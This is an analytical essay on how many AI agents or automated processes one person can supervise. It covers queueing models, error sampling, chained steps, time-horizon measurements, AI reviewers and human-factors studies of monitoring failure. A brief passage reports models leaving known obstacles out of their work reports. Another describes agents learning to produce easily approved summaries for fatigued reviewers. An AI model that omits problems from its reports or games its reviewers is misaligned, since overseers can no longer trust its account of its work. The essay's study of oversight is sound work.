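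A process may call for help less often because it solves more problems by itself or because it guesses, and counting calls does not distinguish the two. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention and finds that how often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses that attention. If an agent can withdraw a question after finding the answer elsewhere, the best policy is to ask more often, and the overall result still improves. Each answer also delays every other task in the queue, so the paper recommends coordinating questions centrally and weighing each one against the attention it uses. Its model assumes that the person's availability in one period doesn't depend on the period before, but real supervisors are away for stretches of time, such as during meetings or after work.

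How many processes one person can supervise also depends on whether the processes flag the right work for review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second system's uncertainty was a better guide to its mistakes. A firm that compared only their accuracy would have missed that the first system needed about a third more review.

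Supervisors spend most of their handling time thinking. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and telling it. They think understanding the situation is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. A good handover therefore saves more time than a quicker way of entering commands. If the matching program in the accounts office shows the delivery note next to the invoice, with the missing boxes marked, the clerk doesn't have to look for them.

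Some processes can also wait more safely than others. An invoice can usually wait until the afternoon, but a drone flying towards a hazard needs attention immediately. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites research on remote supervision in which the time available was one of the strongest predictors of whether people took over successfully, often more important than experience. When only some calls are urgent, the supervisor can take those first. *Nonpreemptive Priorities in Machine Interference* extends the queue model to groups of machines with different priorities, where the attendant finishes the current repair before moving to the most urgent machine. If one of the 12 processes in the example had priority, its calls would wait less than five minutes on average. The others would wait somewhat longer, because the total amount of work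 would stay the same.

Supervisors can also share a queue. *Machine-repairmen problem* gives an example with 60 machines and ten repairers. Each machine runs for two days on average, takes half a day to repair and makes one part per day while running. If each repairer has six machines, the factory makes 35.3 parts a day. If pairs of repairers share 12 machines, it makes 37.4, and if all ten share all 60, it makes 39.7, close to the maximum of 40 that ten repairers could sustain. Sharing helps because no repairer stands idle while a colleague has a queue. In the office example, two supervisors who share 24 processes would cut the average wait from 9.9 minutes to 6.3. But each would need to understand twice as many processes, and they could lose the benefit if that made them slower.

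### When calls are not independent or alike

These results assume that processes call for help independently of one another. They stay the same if running times are more regular than assumed, but they don't hold if a shared cause stops several processes at once. Suppose a database that all 12 processes use goes down, and they all call at the same time. The supervisor needs an hour to handle the calls one by one. The last process waits 55 minutes, and the average wait is 27.5 minutes, almost three times the normal average. If the calls were independent, all 12 processes would be stopped together for only about one minute in 94,000.

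A power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights could make a fleet of driverless cars all call for help at once, and a faulty update could do the same to agents that run on one AI model. Sharing a queue does not help, because two supervisors sharing 24 calls still need an hour, as they would with 12 calls each. Spare staff would help, and so would a display showing that the calls have one cause, since a supervisor might then be able to fix that cause once. Sztrik mentions queueing models in which calls tend to arrive together, but to use one, a firm would have to estimate how often shared failures happen, and it may have seen very few.

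The model also leaves out the time it takes to switch between processes. A supervisor who turns from one problem to another must recall what the second process does and what it was doing. If this adds two minutes to each call in the example, a supervisor of 12 processes is busy 93% of the time and the average wait rises from 9.9 minutes to 23. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this time separately, because their software recorded which drone an operator had selected but not when the operator had understood its situation. Olsen and Goodrich expect switching to take longer when the robots differ, because the user must also keep their different abilities in mind. A person can thus supervise more processes if they are copies of one program than if they are different programs, even if the number of calls from each process is the same.

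Supervisors may also work faster under pressure. In the model, each call takes five minutes on average however long the queue is, but a supervisor with six calls waiting may spend only two minutes on each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more than people can review. Repeated requests for approval tire reviewers until they approve by reflex, and this can continue for a long time before a failure reveals it. Meanwhile, waiting times would get shorter, so a manager who tracked only the queue would think the supervisor was coping well.

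### Errors that raise no call

Every calculation so far concerns processes that stop and ask for help. A silent failure never enters the queue, so a process with many of them looks easy to supervise. The supervisor has to inspect unflagged work, usually a sample, to find these failures.

Suppose one output in 200 is wrong, and a supervisor inspects a random 5% of outputs and recognises every error she sees. The chance that any given output is both wrong and inspected is 1/200 × 1/20, or 1 in 4,000, so on average she catches the first error after 4,000 outputs. By then the process has made 20 errors, and 19 have gone through. There is a 37% chance that she has caught nothing after 4,000 outputs, and the process would have to produce about 12,000 for her to be 95% sure of catching at least one error. If she recognises only 60% of the errors she looks at, the average number of outputs before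 her first catch rises from 4,000 to about 6,700.

Randomly sampling a larger share of outputs finds errors sooner, but even a perfect checker still inspects an average of 200 outputs for each error she finds. She can find more errors per inspection by choosing riskier outputs, such as invoices that are unusually large or come from new suppliers. If the riskiest 5% of outputs contained half the errors, inspecting only those would catch the first error after an average of 400 outputs had been produced, compared with 4,000 for a random 5% sample. Some random checks would still be worthwhile, because errors also occur where nobody expects them, and a sample of risky cases does not show how common errors are overall.

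The person who handles the calls also has to do the inspections. If each of the 12 processes produces 20 outputs an hour and each check takes one minute, inspecting 5% of the outputs takes 12 minutes an hour. Calls take the other 48 minutes, so the supervisor has no time left, and it would still take her about 17 hours on average to catch the first error. She could supervise seven processes if she did both jobs and stayed under the 70% limit, little more than half the 13 that simple fan-out allowed. This estimate doesn't include time for switching or for calls that arrive together.

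## What widening the loop means

"Widening the loop" has no settled definition and could reasonably refer to three different changes. First, a system may do more work between human checks. At the accounts desk, the clerk might stop checking how the programs read, match and book each invoice and check only the finished payment. Second, a supervisor may take on more systems at once. The clerk might keep all her checks and also supervise a second office's programs. Third, more people may get a say in what a system does. The firm might ask its suppliers what should happen when an invoice is in dispute, and write the programs' rules accordingly.

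For a supervisor, the most useful meaning is a longer stretch of work between checks, because each check then has to cover more. This often leads to one person supervising more processes, since a process that needs fewer checks leaves time for others. But a person can also run many systems without letting any of them go far unchecked. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four AI agents at once and over 10% were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Those counts do not show how far each agent got before someone checked its work.

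*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) is about who gets a say. Rahwan accepts that a person in the loop can correct a system's mistakes and gives the public somebody to hold accountable. This is enough when everyone wants the same thing, such as a safe landing, but a rule for steering millions of driverless cars that protects passengers may put pedestrians at more risk, and no operator can settle that trade-off by watching carefully. Rahwan wants society to agree on such trade-offs and on who bears the burdens, and then to monitor whether the system complies. He and his colleagues had collected over 30 million decisions from a public survey about driverless cars in moral dilemmas. A survey can show that people disagree, but somebody still has to decide between them. Consulting more people also doesn't change how often anyone checks the system's work.

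### Joining the pieces

A firm lengthens the stretch between checks by joining neighbouring processes, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. The supervisor sets the task at the start and examines the result at the end. She no longer has to do the handovers and intermediate checks, but she can't easily see where a run went wrong. If a finished payment is wrong, the fault may lie in the reading, the matching or the booking, and she has to work backwards to find it.

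*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of when joining steps is worthwhile. A job consists of steps in a fixed order, and the firm needs all of them. A worker can do a step by hand, or have an AI system attempt it and check the output herself, repeating this until an attempt succeeds. If each attempt takes her A minutes to request and check and succeeds with probability q, the step takes her A/q minutes on average.

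The AI can also do several consecutive steps before she checks anything, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain. She then checks only the last output, but every step has to succeed in the same attempt:

cost of a chain = A(last step) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Adding a step to a chain makes each attempt less likely to succeed but adds no further check. A chain is worth forming if it takes less time than the fastest way of doing the same steps separately. Demirer and colleagues give a three-step example, whose figures can be read as minutes.

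| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, with its check | AI's chance of success | Cheapest way to do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 25 (by hand) |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 6 (by hand) |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 (with AI) |

The steps take 35.4 minutes when done separately. As a chain they take 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. An attempt at the chain succeeds about one time in four, but a failed attempt takes only four minutes to check.

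The firm gives the AI step 2, even though the AI is bad at it, because this lets the chain extend to step 1, which takes 25 minutes by hand. Joining only steps 2 and 3 would increase the time from 10.4 minutes to 14.8. If the AI succeeded at step 2 only one time in ten, the full chain would take 47 minutes, and the worker would do better to go back to doing the first two steps by hand.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose a job includes two steps that each take eight minutes by hand. With AI, each attempt takes six minutes and has a 70% chance of success, so either step alone would take 8.6 minutes on average, and a worker would do it by hand. If the two steps are next to each other, one check covers both and the pair takes an average of 12.2 minutes instead of 16. If they are separated by steps that the AI does badly, the firm may have no use for AI at all. A manager who only counts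 the steps that AI can do may therefore overestimate the savings. For the same reason, a better AI system may bring little benefit until it is reliable enough for a longer chain, and then a lot.

Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns in data on which tasks people have AI do. Steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than expected by chance. AI was more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also did the neighbouring steps, and workflows with scattered AI-suited steps used AI for a smaller share of the work. The researchers had to use a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order, but they also used business processes whose order practitioners had documented. The results are consistent with their model but don't prove it. For example, neighbouring steps may use the same software, so a worker who has opened an AI tool for one step finds it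 convenient to use for the next.

The model relies on two generous assumptions about failure. One is that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, whereas real failures often repeat. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the nonprofit METR tracks the abilities of AI agents, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 performed on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every failure in the three-step example repeated, the worker should try the chain once and, if it fails, fall back on the old arrangement. That would take about 30 minutes on average, so most of the saving would disappear.

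The other assumption is that the worker recognises every failure. In the model, faulty work costs time but never leaves the building.

### Ten steps and one check

Suppose a job has ten steps, and a system gets each one wrong 2% of the time. A supervisor who checks every step spends two minutes on each and catches 80% of the errors. The chance that a given step passes on an error is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.996¹⁰, or 3.9%. Checking takes her 20 minutes per job. (She also has an error to correct in about one job in six, which adds a little time.)

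Now suppose she checks only the finished job. Because nobody corrects errors along the way, 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%, of jobs reach her with at least one error. The final check takes six minutes and catches 60% of the faulty jobs. Each job she catches takes another 40 minutes, because she has to find the error and redo whatever depended on it. She spends an average of 6 + 0.183 × 0.6 × 40, or 10.4, minutes per job, and 7.3% of jobs still contain an error after her check.

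| Arrangement | Minutes per job | Jobs that leave faulty | Jobs in an eight-hour day | Faulty jobs leaving per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check after every step | 20 | 3.9% | 24 | 0.9 |
| One final check that catches 60% | 10.4 | 7.3% | 46 | 3.4 |
| One final check that catches 79% | 11.8 | 3.8% | 41 | 1.6 |

The wider loop nearly halves her time per job and nearly doubles the share of jobs that go out with errors. She saves 9.6 minutes on every job and lets through an extra error on about one job in 30. The change is therefore worthwhile if an error that gets through takes less than about 4.7 hours to fix. A repair booked to the wrong department takes a few minutes to correct, but a payment to a fraudster may cost far more than 4.7 hours' wages.

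She could also spend some of the saved time on a more careful final check. To match the step checks, the final check would have to catch about 79% of faulty jobs. At that catch rate, it could take up to 14 minutes, instead of six, before the wider loop became slower than checking every step. Whether 14 minutes would be enough depends on how easy it is to spot errors in the finished job.

Longer chains need more reliable steps. With 20 steps at the same 2% error rate, 33% of jobs would arrive faulty. To keep the faulty share near 18%, the system would have to halve its error rate to 1% per step.

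The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they rarely are. If the same difficult jobs cause errors at every step, fewer jobs end up faulty. In the extreme case, 2% of jobs go wrong at all ten steps and the rest at none. Each step still has a 2% error rate, but only 2% of jobs arrive faulty instead of 18.3%, which makes a single final check much more attractive. Dependence can also make errors harder to see, as with the old dent that the insurer's system mistook for a new one. A final check that catches 60% of unrelated errors might catch far fewer of those that later steps have built on, even though someone checking the first step against the original document would have had a good chance of catching them.

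The estimate of 40 minutes for rework also applies only if somebody can redo the work. If step 6 sends money abroad, a check after step 10 may only reveal the loss. A supervisor can put a check just before the irreversible step and let the system run freely before and after it. In the example, 9.6% of jobs have an error by the end of step 5, and a check there that catches 60% of them leaves 3.8% at the moment of payment. It may be better still to have the system prepare payments but hold them until the end, or draft letters without sending them, so that one check can cover the whole job while it can still be undone.

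In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) apply similar reasoning to what a system may do. They would give a system more scope only where there is evidence for such things as failure detection and safe recovery, not simply because it is more capable. They point out that the work of a narrow coding agent, with automatic tests and a record of every change, may be easier to verify than that of a stronger general system clicking through someone's account, in which case the weaker system could have the wider loop.

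### Time horizons

METR's measurements of AI agents seem to be a direct guide to how wide a loop can be. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating their success rate to the human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the human times at which the curve predicts those success rates.

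Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests included few very long tasks and that METR often had to estimate how long people would need for them. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 80% horizon is much shorter. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads it as about four hours for Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and Naam cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours.

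In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that called for judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. One task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful.

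Results from ordinary work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

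Naam concludes that the METR chart is badly misleading about real work, but part of the gap comes from how each organisation measures time. METR's human testers are new to each task, and Naam himself notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A job that counts as four hours on METR's scale might take someone at OpenAI who knows the code half an hour. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much office work lacks.

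A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, so even a perfectly accurate one would not give a safe interval between checks. METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one left alone for four hours might do far more than four hours of human work.

At an 80% success rate, one task in five fails, and an agent doing five such tasks in a row would complete all of them only about a third of the time. A firm that needs 99% reliability can't look up the time horizon, because METR doesn't publish one at that level. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If failures came at a constant rate per hour of work, a four-hour horizon at 80% would shrink to about 11 minutes at 99%. But the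 rate may not be constant. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Within that range, checking more often might do little to make each stretch of work between checks more reliable, although it would still catch errors sooner.

The figures could be quite inaccurate. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated them with more allowance for uncertainty about the human times. The estimated speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at four hours could then be anything from under two hours to more than nine.

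Averages also hide differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of AI models and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run them. A success rate doesn't measure how much harm a failure does or whether anyone will notice it. An agent that fails half the time can safely work on code all night if automatic tests reject the bad attempts by morning, while one that succeeds 99% of the time may still need approval for each payment. To set an interval, a firm would have to do a calculation like the one for the ten steps, using its own error rates for that kind of work, the errors its checks catch, and the harm done by those they miss.

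### AI reviewers

A firm can also have a second AI system review each finished job before it reaches the supervisor and send back any that appear faulty. In the ten-step example, suppose this reviewer catches 70% of the faulty jobs and the first system corrects them. The supervisor still checks every job and catches 60% of the remaining faulty ones.

| Reviewer | Jobs that reach the supervisor faulty | Jobs that leave faulty | Her minutes per job |
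|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 7.3% | 10.4 |
| Catches 70% of all faulty jobs | 5.5% | 2.2% | 7.3 |
| Shares half of the errors, catches 70% of the rest | 11.9% | 4.8% | 8.9 |

With a good reviewer, fewer faulty jobs get through than when the supervisor checked all ten steps, and she spends little more than a third as much time. In the last row, the two systems tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both run on the same model and misread an ambiguous contract in the same way. The reviewer then misses every job with a shared error, and more faulty jobs get through than with the step checks.

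Adding reviewers of the same kind would not solve this. If half of the faulty jobs contain errors that all the systems share, at least 9.1% of jobs will reach the supervisor faulty, however many reviewers the firm adds. With three reviewers that had unrelated blind spots and each caught 70%, only 0.5% of jobs would. The supervisor may also do worse than assumed in the table, because a reviewer that removes the obvious errors leaves her the difficult ones. If she caught only 30% of those, 3.8% of jobs would leave faulty even with the good reviewer, about the same as with the step checks.

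Zhu and Cai list correlated failure as a drawback of using several agents together. They also argue that verification should compare the actual state of things with the goal, instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. At the accounts desk, the reviewer should therefore see the invoice, the delivery note and the bank's record of the payment, rather than rely on the worker system's account of what it did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. A reviewer that read only such a report might see no sign of the problem. Using a different model for the review may also help, and an ordinary program can check the arithmetic without making the same misreadings as a language model.

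The supervisor would save more time by checking only the jobs the reviewer flags, because she could skip the six-minute check on most jobs. But faulty jobs that the reviewer passed would then go out without a human check. These would make up 5.5% of all jobs with the good reviewer and 11.9% with the one that shares errors. The reviewer is also a narrow automated process, and its misses are silent failures, so she still has to sample the work it passes. In 100 jobs that had been through review and correction, a thorough inspection would find about five or six faulty ones with the good reviewer and about 12 with the other. A few such samples would give the firm a fair idea of which reviewer it has.

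## Experiments on how well people monitor automation

A supervisor's chance of recognising an error depends on how often errors occur, what else the supervisor is doing at the time, and how recently they did the work themselves. Automation changes all three, mostly for the worse. The calculations so far have assumed a fixed chance, such as 60% at a final check.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives the best-known account of why people who monitor automation have trouble taking over from it. It deals mainly with industrial plants, where engineers automated normal running and left operators to monitor it and step in when something went wrong. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. But skills fade without use, so an operator who has watched a machine for years may be a beginner again when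 he has to take over. Conditions are also likely to be unusual then, so he needs more skill than average, and he starts without knowing what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was no easier. People can't watch for rare faults for long, so an alarm has to detect them, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If the computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by hand, which their successors would not have.

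Her paper is an argument a few pages long that draws on other people's studies. Some parts have held up better than others.

### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, radar operators looking for submarines seemed to miss more echoes as a watch went on. Norman Mackworth imitated their task with a plain dial in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved round the dial in small steps, one a second, and 12 times in each half hour it made a double step, which the watcher had to report. Over a two-hour session, watchers missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

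Bainbridge cites Mackworth for the claim that nobody, however motivated, can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The claim is stronger than Mackworth's results support, because his watchers were still catching nearly three quarters of the signals at the end of two hours. That rate would be disastrous on a submarine patrol but might be good enough for finding misbooked laptop repairs.

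People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent pictures of other objects, like the contents of a suitcase on an X-ray screen. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

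Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, offered a less worrying explanation for why people miss rare targets. People who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times get quick at it, and may respond before they have finished looking. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, many of the misses disappeared. An office could easily do the same with an undo button. Hasty responses are a less plausible explanation for misses in hospitals, where doctors take much longer over an image.

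Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe had mammogram specialists look for the same cancers in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the specialists missed 30% of these cancers when they appeared among ordinary clinic cases and 12% when they appeared in a set where cancer was common. The images and the readers' training were the same, so most of the difference presumably came from how often the readers expected to find cancer. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, by one of the researchers, notes that the team picked these cases for the study and that the results don't measure the hospital's overall performance. The article suggests that about half of all missed cancers might be due to rarity. It adds that people have little voluntary control over the effect, so telling readers that the work is important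 won't remove it.

People miss much rarer targets even more often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of trials from a game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items may also have been less familiar or harder to see, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

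If an AI reviewer removes most faulty jobs before they reach the supervisor, she will therefore probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, even if they are no harder to spot, because she sees errors less often. A firm that tests its supervisors on a batch in which half the documents are wrong will overestimate the share of errors they catch in normal work, where errors are rarer.

### Steady machines and busy people

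Supervisors of automation usually have other work to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment on how this affects their monitoring. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

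After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. This effect is called complacency, though the word suggests more laziness than the experiment found. When people had only the monitoring task, they did it very well, whether or not the reliability varied. People with three tasks had apparently shifted their attention to the two that needed it, which is sensible when a machine always behaves the same way. The result also counts against the simplest reading of Bainbridge and Mackworth, in which dull monitoring is hopeless by itself, because at least over half an hour, having other work impaired monitoring more than having nothing else to do.

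Automation bias includes accepting a machine's recommendation when better evidence is in plain view. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students did a simplified flying task with 100 events that required a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and other instruments never did.

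| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no alert | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The second row counts any response as correct, because the question was whether the student had noticed. The "about 6" is what remains of the total after subtracting the other rows.)

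Students with the aid did better overall than students without it, but much worse when it was wrong. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to announce, against 0.18 for students who had no aid and so kept looking at the gauges. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 81% when it was right 94% of the time, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain their errors. The aid also didn't free them to do something else better, since their steering was no more accurate and they found the task just as hard.

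Whether the aid helped overall depends on how harmful each kind of error is. With it, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If a mistake on one of those 12 did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without the aid. If the aid had failed on 12 events in 1,000, the same gain per ordinary event would have added about 125 correct responses. Even if its users had then got all 12 failures wrong, those mistakes would have had to be more than ten times as harmful as ordinary ones to outweigh the gain. A more reliable machine can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching its failures and still be the better choice, though not if a single failure can do enough harm, such as emptying a bank account.

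### Approval and veto under test

The experiments above gave each person one machine, but Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper (2002) had 12 people each control one, two and four simulated drones on a mission to find targets. The participants worked by hand, by consent (they approved each action the computer proposed) and by exception (the computer acted unless they vetoed it). The computer's advice was always right for half of the participants and right 95% of the time for the other half, who weren't told this beforehand.

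Performance was clearly better in some respects under management by consent, where the computer waited for an answer, than under manual control or management by exception, where the computer acted without waiting. With only six people for each level of advice, the experiment can't show when approvals become too much work. The four drones may also have sent few enough requests for people to read each one, which a clerk releasing 86 transfers at once is unlikely to do.

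Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on how automation affects human performance. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over later stages of a task (from gathering information to choosing an action and carrying it out) or does more of the work within a stage. As the degree rose, people's routine performance improved and their workload fell, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse after the automation failed. These losses were most likely when systems moved from analysing information to selecting an action.

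This is a reason to give a supervisor a matching program that shows the invoice and the delivery note side by side, rather than one that only recommends payment. The first saves her less time, but she still has to form her own view, which she needs when the program is wrong.

Newer experiments have begun testing the same choice with AI agents. *Plan-Then-Execute* (Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. The arrangement could work well when the plan was good and people were involved where needed during execution. But a plan that only looked plausible could mislead people about how far to trust the agent.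 Each person dealt with one agent at a time, so the experiment does not show how they would divide their attention among several.

### Losing the skill

Bainbridge's warning about fading skills is hard to test in a laboratory because skills take months to fade. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes small growths that could become cancerous. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had started using an AI system to point out these growths. The doctors still did some examinations without the system, and the researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before it arrived.

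Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients. When they later worked without it again, they found one in 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One possible explanation is that they had got used to relying on AI to flag growths, and looked less carefully without it.

The study was observational, however. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors may have been busier. Allowing for chance alone, the fall could be anywhere from about two to about ten percentage points. Three months is also rather quick for doctors to lose a skill built on thousands of examinations. A change of habit fits the timing at least as well, and habits might be easier to restore. A hospital could distinguish lost skill from changed habits by withdrawing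 the system for a few weeks and seeing whether detection recovered.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to software agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents weakens the attention, judgement and knowledge of the work that supervision needs. When people get more plans, explanations and requests than they can read, they begin to approve by reflex. They also do less of the work themselves, so they become less able to tell when it is wrong.

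Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was correct. They also cite a study of experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other evidence includes developers' own accounts of boredom and early findings of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

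These findings don't directly show that supervisors lose their ability to check work. A developer who trusts the tests because she has six other things to do may still be able to read the code when she has time. Brain recordings of people writing essays don't show how well those people would later find mistakes in someone else's essay. Most of the people in these studies were also using AI to do their own work. Mitchell and colleagues deliberately treat the user and the overseer as the same person, which is realistic for a developer with a coding agent but less so for a clerk who checks payments full time.

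Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. If developers train agents on people's approvals, tired reviewers will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, and the agents will learn to produce more of them. A direct test of the main claim would randomly assign people to spend several months either doing a job by hand or supervising agents that do it, and then give everyone the same faulty work to check.

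People may adapt to supervising agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. One reply to this objection is that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. That difference explains why adapting is harder, but not why it should be impossible. The Lowell weavers did learn to manage a third loom at full speed, but they could see every mistake from a broken thread, whereas a supervisor who never hears about the errors she let through can't learn from them.

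### From the laboratory to the workplace

An employer might reasonably doubt that these results apply to her staff. Skitka's participants were students doing an unfamiliar task for course credit, and Parasuraman's sessions lasted half an hour. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events, and a firm would have stopped using a program that failed that often.

Inexperience explains only part of the problem. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained screeners also miss rare targets, but these screeners had only just finished training. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) provided a better test by comparing radiologists with different levels of experience. They showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists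 rated about 80% of the images correctly and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20% and 46%.

Experiments probably overstate how well people would catch failures at work, because automation fails more often in experiments. In both the luggage game and the mammography study, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. A supervisor whose programs fail once in 10,000 outputs may therefore miss a larger share of failures than Skitka's students did, although she will have far fewer failures to catch.

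Session length is the hardest part of the objection to answer. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. But practice in an experiment differs from years in a job, where people learn which supplier sends strange invoices and which program breaks after an update. They also have colleagues and face consequences for their mistakes. The experiments are good evidence about what makes monitoring worse, but their percentages are a poor guide to how many errors a particular clerk will miss, which her employer would have to measure.

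### Remedies that researchers have tested

One way to measure how well a supervisor monitors automation is to plant known errors in the work and count how many she finds. If she finds 12 out of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If she finds 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The planted errors must be removed before anyone acts on them.

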